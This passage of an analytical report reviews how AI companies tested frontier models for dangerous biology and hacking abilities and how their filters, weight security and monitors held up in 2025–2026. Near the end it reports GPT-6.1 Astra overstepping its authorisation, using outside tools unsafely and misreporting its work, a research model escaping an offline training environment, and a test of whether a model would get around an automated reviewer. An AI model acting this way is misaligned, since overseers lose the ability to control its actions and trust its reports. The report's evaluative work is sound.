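### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best available comparison. In late June, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quoted a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This counts against the idea that the government restricted Fable 5 only because it disliked Anthropic.

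The two companies still got very different treatment, with OpenAI receiving a request before its launch and Anthropic a binding order after its own. Hostility to Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could Amodei's refusal to withdraw the model, or the fact that Fable 5 was already in public use. OpenAI had also been working with the administration on its release since before the Fable 5 shutdown. A purely technical motive is open to doubt too, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, by Anthropic's account, it could do everything in Amazon's report. Officials may have thought a bypass was more worrying in a stronger model, but they did not make that argument in the letter to Anthropic.

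The White House had previewed GPT-5.6's abilities before making its request. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's figures, which partly support the "Mythos-like" description. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a full exploit by itself. OpenAI judged the model below its Critical threshold.

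A limited release could also have served OpenAI's interests. According to the Miami Herald, the company had confidentially filed for a share offering on 8 June. The essay *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* called the government's restrictions "great marketing" for AI companies. It also warned that officials could use the same power to shape what models tell people about politics, but offered no evidence that they had done so. OpenAI publicly complained that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the norm. That complaint doesn't rule out a commercial benefit, because a company can enjoy the attention and still want the restriction to end.

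In its 26 June announcement, OpenAI openly attributed the limited preview to the government's request, but it also described its own phased release as a response to uncertainty about the model's abilities. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The announcement tied wider access to further testing and coordination but named no test result that would end the preview. Both companies asked the administration for a fixed process to replace these case-by-case decisions.

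## When companies said a model lacked dangerous abilities, did their tests show it?

Companies release many more models than they withhold. In the spring of 2025, the safety reason they usually gave for a release was that the model was not yet capable of serious harm. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each made this claim about a leading model and published test scores to support it.

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking the companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the test scores were not enough to show safety. He wrote that the companies rarely explained why strong results indicated safety, and that their testers got less out of the models than users could. The companies' own documents support these general complaints, but not all of his examples. The same month, Epoch AI's *Do the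 biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined eight companies' biology tests.

### OpenAI's o3 "on the cusp"

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and judged it below the High threshold in biology, which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* said that several tests showed OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of this ability and that the company expected them to cross the threshold soon. A claim so close to the threshold needs precise evidence, and OpenAI had four tests.

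| Test | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, with refusals removed | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting, one correct answer per question | Above the human average, like every model tested | 40% on average |
| Finding the error in a laboratory protocol, open-ended | Below the median expert, except for one version | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus |
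| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | Between the two expert scores | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus |

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on the last three tests. This is right for virology, half right for practical knowledge, and mostly wrong for protocols. On the protocol test, the only version of o3 that beat the median expert could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse requests, and it still scored below the expert consensus.

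The main complaint still holds because OpenAI didn't explain which results kept o3 below High or what results would have put it there. Comparisons with experts are also only an indirect test of a threshold about novices, because a novice with an expert adviser still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work. The model could therefore have scored as well as an expert and still been below High, but OpenAI didn't make that argument in the system card.

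OpenAI had faced the same objection over an earlier model, o1-preview. The essay *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) pointed out that the company released the model while still developing a hands-on laboratory test. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* still listed laboratory studies with novices as research the company was investing in.

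### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison

Google DeepMind launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI safety promises* (2025) noted. It had published one by May. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model might lower some barriers but did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the key bottlenecks in causing mass harm.

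Specialists reached this conclusion by judging the model's answers to open-ended questions. The company didn't publish the questions, the answers or any grades. It published scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions, but didn't include expert scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues later added these, and Gemini scored about as well as the experts or better.

Google DeepMind regarded the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. If so, a low score would have supported the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities, but a high score would be weak evidence either way. The scores were high, so the claim depended entirely on the specialists' unpublished judgments, which may well have been right but which readers could not check.

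### Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. The company's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. In the system card for both models, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out this ability in Opus 4, but that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern".

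The most direct evidence was a controlled trial of uplift, meaning how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

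The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, so Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an uplift of five times or more a significant additional risk.

Stein-Perlman called these thresholds absurd. The upper one would require a score of 125% (five times 25%), which is impossible if the maximum is 100%. Ho and Berg noticed the same problem and added that Anthropic had not stated the maximum. An alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means the difference between the two scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. The essay *Claude 4 You* includes a reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and that the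 company measures uplift in several ways.

The lower threshold mattered more in practice. Both models were under it, but Anthropic declined to clear Opus 4 because its result was too close. This was sensible with such small groups. Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. Sonnet 4 would have crossed it only if the control group had averaged 15% or less, which is near the edge of Anthropic's reported margin of error.

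Grading also affects the result. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. After Deloitte updated its marking scheme, the figure for that model was 1.53. A difference of this size could move an unchanged model across the 2.8 line.

The other evidence on Sonnet 4 is mixed. Anthropic set two thresholds for a pair of long virology tasks. A score under 50% would rule out the dangerous ability, one over 80% would indicate that the model had it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, which did not rule out the ability, but Anthropic's only comment was that the model remained below the upper threshold.

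On a set of questions about biological weapons, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both beat experts on 17 of 33, so the test could not distinguish the model that Anthropic cleared from the one it didn't. Anthropic also repeatedly notes in the card that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman objected, a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous.

Deloitte's specialists provided better support for Anthropic's conclusion. They questioned the models over three days and found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared. The conclusion is plausible, but the published case for it relies on one small trial and on expert judgments that readers can't inspect. The trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the final one.

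### The hacking claims

All three companies also said their models lacked dangerous hacking abilities. These abilities are easier to test than biological ones, because an attempted break-in either works or doesn't.

OpenAI wrote that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of them. OpenAI never defined "sufficiently", and Stein-Perlman pointed out that another of its products, Deep Research, had solved 70%. OpenAI also cited tests on two simulated networks, one deliberately easy, which Stein-Perlman did not address separately. o3 could not complete an attack on either network unless testers gave it part of the solution. OpenAI ran the harder one 30 times in each setup, and a model with a 10% chance of success per run would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time. An outside company, Pattern Labs, also found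 that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges and would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Together, the network tests and Pattern Labs' findings are reasonably good evidence that o3, as tested in April 2025, lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

Google DeepMind's results were closer to the dangerous level. In the May model card, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of 12 hard challenges, enough to pass an internal early-warning threshold, and the company wrote that the model struggled with "most" of them. *Gemini 2.5*, a longer Google report from June, stated that a later version solved six of 12 and struggled with "many". Both times the company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but it never published the score that would have changed this conclusion. It did announce that it was testing more often and speeding up work on protections.

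Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking ability. It concluded that its models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" and named tests on simulated networks as the key indicators. For the three largest networks, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Stein-Perlman says had already passed the tests on two of them. It gave no scores, so outsiders could not check this key evidence.

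### Why tests miss abilities

A model can do at least as much as it did in a test, and may be able to do more. OpenAI acknowledged this in the o3 system card when it called its results "a lower bound for potential capabilities". A company that says a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore also needs to argue that the model's real ability isn't much higher than its test results. Several features of a test affect how far its results fall below that ability.

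*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented Meta's tests of how well language models could attack software. None of the models came close to passing the tests of finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*. Two months later, Google security researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran some of the tests with a better setup. Their *Project Naptime* recommended letting the model pursue different ideas in separate attempts and checking the results automatically. They also let the model reason at length and use tools. The score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

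Stein-Perlman doesn't think that the model was dangerous even with the better setup. Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests had not established it.

Anthropic's 2025 biology tests had a milder version of this problem. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three of four sets of laboratory questions but did badly on the fourth, which tested reading figures. Anthropic's threshold required a model to match people on all four, so Opus 4 stayed below it. But the model was tested without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real user would have. Anthropic had earlier declared the same test saturated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no longer valid for ruling anything out. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not repeat this statement for the newer models.

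**One attempt or many.** If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. A company that reports the average will therefore report 10%, even though an attacker who can try 30 times and recognise a success will almost always get one.

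Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again. In Anthropic's test of "creative biology", Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. If each answer had an independent 45% chance of being right, the best-of-30 score would have been almost 100%. Some questions must have been much harder for the model than others, and the extra attempts helped little on those.

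Anthropic considered the average more realistic here, because an attacker would not know which of 30 answers to trust. This argument is good for biology but poor for programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic also averaged over ten runs on a set of 42 hard software bugs, and Opus 4 fixed an average of 16.6, below the threshold of half. The company had previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily.

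The choice of statistic can decide the result. Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model, and set the threshold at an average speed-up of four times. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both beat this in their best runs, but they averaged 3.0 and 1.9, so both counted as below the threshold. On some other AI research tasks, Anthropic reported the best of several runs, so Stein-Perlman overstated the case in writing that it gave its models only one attempt on such tasks.

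RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. A score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means matching a good human-written one. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then recalculated the result using METR's method, and the May model card gives 0.73.

METR's method measures what a model could achieve in a fixed amount of time. Google DeepMind assumed 32 hours for each task, split, for example, into 43 runs of 45 minutes, and for most tasks scored the model on its best run. This is a fair way to measure usefulness, since a researcher would keep only the best result.

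The company corrected the number in May but kept its argument. The card still described the model as "far from matching human performance" and cited its "poor median performance" as a reason to think it couldn't speed up AI research. By June the company had changed the argument. It reported that the best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and explained that it had set its warning threshold above human performance because short, self-contained tasks like these would probably be among the first on which AI matched people. This is reasonable, but the company did not publish the threshold. It had kept the same conclusion even though the score had increased nearly fivefold, and outsiders could not tell how much further the score would have to rise to change it.

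Anthropic and METR also reported very different RE-Bench scores for the same model. On part of the test, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, informally called Sonnet 3.6. METR had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Stein-Perlman attributed the gap to poor elicitation by Anthropic, which had noted only that the scores were "not directly comparable". The rescoring of Gemini suggests that much of the gap may instead have come from how the two organisations combined their runs. Until someone explains the difference, Anthropic's low scores are weak evidence of inability.

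Anthropic's own card has clearer evidence of an elicitation problem. On a set of scaled-down research projects, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that the older model scored higher partly because the prompts had been tuned for it. All three scores were well below the threshold of 0.6, so better prompts might not have changed the verdict. But when a stronger model scores lower, the result probably reflects the test's setup as well as the model's ability.

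On the single-answer version of the virology test, o3 tied with the older o1. It scored higher only on the harder version, where a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A company that used only the single-answer version might have concluded that its new model was no more dangerous than the last.

Anthropic called the virology test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score by any model was only about 44%. The disagreement is mostly about what the test is for. It could no longer rule out expert-level knowledge, because every leading model had outscored the experts. But it could still show which model was better, so a company that stopped using it would lose a useful measure of progress.

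### How tests overstate abilities

A model's true danger in biology may be no higher than tests show, even though better elicitation nearly always raises its score. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous" because the tests leave out much of what makes biological weapons hard to build.

Sceptics emphasise two obstacles. One is manual skill, which people learn by working in a laboratory and can't easily put into words. The other is the laboratory itself, which is expensive and hard to equip without anyone noticing. Multiple-choice questions and written plans capture very little of either, so a model could beat experts on such tests and still be of little use to an amateur. Ho and Berg take these obstacles seriously but think sceptics may exaggerate them. Expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill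 far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

Some high scores don't reflect the ability being tested. When Anthropic tested whether its models could analyse the biology of pathogens, it found they could score very highly on some tasks by remembering or looking up published results. OpenAI had the same worry about web browsing and left browsing results out of several comparisons. The protocol test that o3 took has a different weakness. Its designers put errors into published laboratory methods and asked the model to fix them, but a real attacker could look up the correct method.

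Laboratory trials with novices would answer some of these objections, but they would overstate uplift if the stand-in task was too easy, or if the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They would understate it if the trials were too short, or if the volunteers were less determined than a terrorist.

Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that the models of June 2025 could help amateurs build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

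### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It had never used this level before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the protections unless it could determine that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer do so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared for this step in advance, although it had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need the protections.

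OpenAI took a similar approach that summer. Fortune's *OpenAI future models higher risk aiding bioweapons creation* (2025) reported that in June OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. In July the company launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT agent* that it would treat the system as High in biology as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

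These decisions don't show that the earlier claims that models lacked dangerous abilities were false. OpenAI had predicted in April that its models would soon cross the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was a different system from o3. The precautions also don't show that the newer models were dangerous, since both companies said that question was still open.

OpenAI's verdict on o3 depended heavily on the burden of proof. The company cleared o3 in April because it had not found that the model reached the High threshold. If the rule had been to add protections unless tests clearly ruled the danger out, o3 would probably have failed, since OpenAI thought the model was close to the threshold. The two rules may have differed less in practice than in wording, because OpenAI had already added significant protections to o3 that its policy did not require. But someone who read in April that o3 was below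 the threshold could easily have assumed a comfortable margin that, by OpenAI's own account, did not exist.

### Rule-out tests by late 2026

A company that assumes a model may have a dangerous ability no longer needs tests to rule that ability out, but it still has to show that the model is below the next threshold. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, the company soon ran biology tests to rule out ASL-4, the level at which a model could substantially help state weapons programmes.

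Models kept passing the older tests. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 57% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts. Recent models scored from 79% to 100% on the long virology tasks where Sonnet 4 had fallen between Anthropic's two thresholds. Models still struggled with one older test, which required designing DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. No Claude model could do both in 2025, and Mythos Preview still could not do both reliably.

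In the trial where people planned a virus's reconstruction, those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the two trials are comparable, Mythos Preview would have set off Anthropic's original warning, at 4.5 errors, but not the revised one, at 1.8. Anthropic may have had good reasons for lowering the threshold, but the change affects how this result looks.

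Inability claims continue. In an October summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Opus 5.5 below its higher thresholds for biology and autonomy, and cleared the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 by comparing it with stronger models. Stein-Perlman had criticised this kind of argument for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic compared in 2025 with Opus 4, a model it had been unable to clear. The argument works better when the stronger model is itself below the threshold. The newer version is sound if the evidence about the stronger models is sound, but for automated research that evidence had become much thinner by early 2026, when Anthropic resorted to a survey of 16 staff.

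The change has gone furthest in hacking. In April 2025 OpenAI could point out that o3 was unable to break into a small simulated shop. By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could no longer argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, and relied on safeguards instead.

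## When safety rests on safeguards or good conduct, does the evidence hold up?

If a company accepts that its model may be capable of serious harm, it has to show that its safeguards stop people who try to get past them. It also has to show that the safeguards run everywhere the model is used, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without them. If the model can act by itself, the company also needs evidence of the model's good conduct.

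Companies publish most about how well their filters resist attack, but a filter can only stop the requests it sees:

share of harmful requests stopped = share the filter covers × share it stops where it runs

A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests but runs on only 90% of them stops about 89% overall. Running it on every request would raise that to 99%, while making the filter perfect would raise it only to 90%. The actual share stopped could be lower than 89%, because anyone who learns of an unprotected route will prefer it. Someone who steals the model's weights can also run the model without the filter.

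### Four companies' claims in 2025

By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI all accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Each replied that filters would block dangerous answers and that its security would keep the weights out of extremists' hands. The evidence they offered varied a great deal. (The SL levels below come from the research organisation RAND, whose scale runs up to SL5, roughly the level needed to keep out the most capable states.)

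| Company | Evidence that its protections stop misuse | Claim about theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outline of its filters and decent evidence that they resist attack | Protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against many insiders |
| OpenAI | Much the same, in somewhat less depth | Risk sufficiently reduced; no statement of which attackers it could stop |
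| Google DeepMind | Almost none; its report did not specify that filters block dangerous answers | Meets SL2, which is credible but probably too low to stop capable criminals |
| xAI | Very low rates of harmful answers, although the model answered direct questions about a nerve agent | Able to stop a motivated attacker who is not a state; no supporting evidence |

xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow, in which case the answers about the nerve agent don't show that they failed. But it had not explained what the filters covered, so outsiders couldn't tell.

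Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the insider threats its standard had to cover. That day, in the same month it first had to meet the standard, Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general and called the change minor. The change may matter more than that suggests, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access.

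Anthropic and OpenAI had the best evidence that their filters worked when switched on. Nobody outside the companies could check whether the filters were always on, and Anthropic's were not always on.

### Eleven months without the filters

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the problem in its August 2026 risk report.

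Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that the checks at many vendors could not have kept out even the less capable attackers it worries about. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Reviewers therefore received no warnings, and staff could find dangerous conversations later only by reading the raw transcripts. The Next Web does not report what first alerted the company.

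Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

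The conclusion is probably right, since few people want to build such weapons and fewer would have known that the filters were off. But the review was least thorough for red-teaming, where it mattered most. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could ask for dangerous material without arousing suspicion, yet staff read only 30 of about 378 red-teaming transcripts. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no misuse in those 30 is consistent with misuse in up to 34 of the full set.

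The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also questions whether Anthropic is right to be reassured by short conversations, since an attacker stuck on one problem might need only a single good answer. But that answer would still have had to appear in the transcripts, and Anthropic's search was designed to find one.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026, when the gap was still open, from "very low" to "low". It admits that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It revised the rating less because of anything the contractors did than because it believes the gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

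A second failure on the same platforms supports that worry. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access route had been open for several weeks, and the company's own monitoring had not found it. For roughly two weeks, the contractors could access Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

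None of this shows that Anthropic's protections are worse than its rivals'. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable, but that may be because rivals haven't looked.

### Filters and security since 2025

Safeguards matter more than they did in 2025, because Anthropic has withdrawn part of its earlier assurance about biology. In a report quoted by WDBO, an American radio station, the company said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It wrote of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance". It therefore added stronger filters, which also restrict many questions with legitimate scientific uses.

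In May 2026 Anthropic also redrew its threshold for novel weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant help, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it makes "below the threshold" a weaker assurance in 2026 than it was in 2025.

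Outside testers still find weaknesses that the company's own people miss. thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This is a good reason to give AISI access for testing, and a reason to treat a company's failure to break its own filters as only modest evidence that they are secure.

Security against theft appears to have improved less than the models have. thezvi notes that Anthropic still protects its weights to the ASL-3 standard, which it adopted for Claude Opus 4, and that this protection still does not cover attacks by states. Anthropic has started research projects aimed at much stronger security, but these do not yet protect the weights. OpenAI reports that it now encrypts saved copies of its models and isolates its development systems more strictly, but its launch overview for GPT-6 Astra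 does not specify which attackers these measures should stop.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

In the boldest safeguard claim so far, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards met its Preparedness Framework's standard for models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and released the model in September. The standard requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

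Fortune reported that until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". This earlier limit was simpler. The two rules are hard to compare directly, but "medium" was at least a specific level, while outsiders cannot measure whether a risk is "sufficiently" small.

The evidence for the rating itself is strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-building on which Mythos Preview had stood out in the spring. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The security company Irregular tested the model separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real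 software and hardware, compared with 17% for Sol, though neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

OpenAI had to protect against criminals who might use Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody asked for. To prevent criminal use, it set stricter limits for users it considers high-risk, in addition to its refusals, filters and account monitoring. To catch harmful actions by the model, it monitors every outside use in which Astra operates tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power, and it warned customers that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

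Running the monitors on all such use addresses the weakness Anthropic found in its own system. OpenAI had learned a similar lesson that summer. It believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, OpenAI had adequate protections but was not using them where the model was most likely to do damage.

Safeguards can also weaken from one version to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it disclosed that both had become easier to jailbreak during development and that it had adjusted their refusals in response. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the adjustment only partly made up for the loss. A good result for one version is therefore limited evidence about the next.

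### The UK's hardest network test

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI built the network with a security company, SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the fictional company's research systems.

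| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which makes a true success rate below about 78% on this network unlikely. AISI had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to stay unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

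The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, watched for or responded to intruders. One of Windows' stronger defences was off for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services or real users. AISI also made a setup error that gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, but they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models could do once they had a foothold, and is much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

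However, AISI regards the result as a minimum, because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a skilled person guiding it could have improved it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a competent security team, but he urged organisations to reassess their defences.

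The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. The safeguards were not running, so the result is not evidence of whether they work, but it does show how much depends on them. At $168 a run, cost would stop very few criminals, so an attacker who got past the safeguards or stole the weights would only have to get into a network and stay unnoticed there.

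### A model withheld for its conduct

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for "staying within scope and authorization", or for how it reported its work to users.

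Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in testing, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not always accurately report what it had done. According to Jain, OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than its predecessors, but a persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit it should respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would investigate what caused the decline.

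OpenAI's stated reason for the delay is fairly believable, although the timing was convenient and the company gave no figures. A company looking for good publicity would more naturally call its model too powerful than admit that the model oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI also lost a planned launch. The announcement came the day before both its developer conference and a White House meeting for AI executives, and Associated Press (2026) described the delay as part of a wider industry push to slow down.

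OpenAI had other reasons to worry about its models' conduct that month. On 20 September, a research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got out of an offline training environment and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that stopping the training run took about two and a half hours more. The alarm worked well, but the response was slow for models of this kind, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run took a little over five hours. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

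### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra that disagree

At launch, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, and the company's own tests supported this. In one test, an automated reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, and the model could stop, find a safer way or try to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. It also didn't attack the off-limits targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had been inclined to attack.

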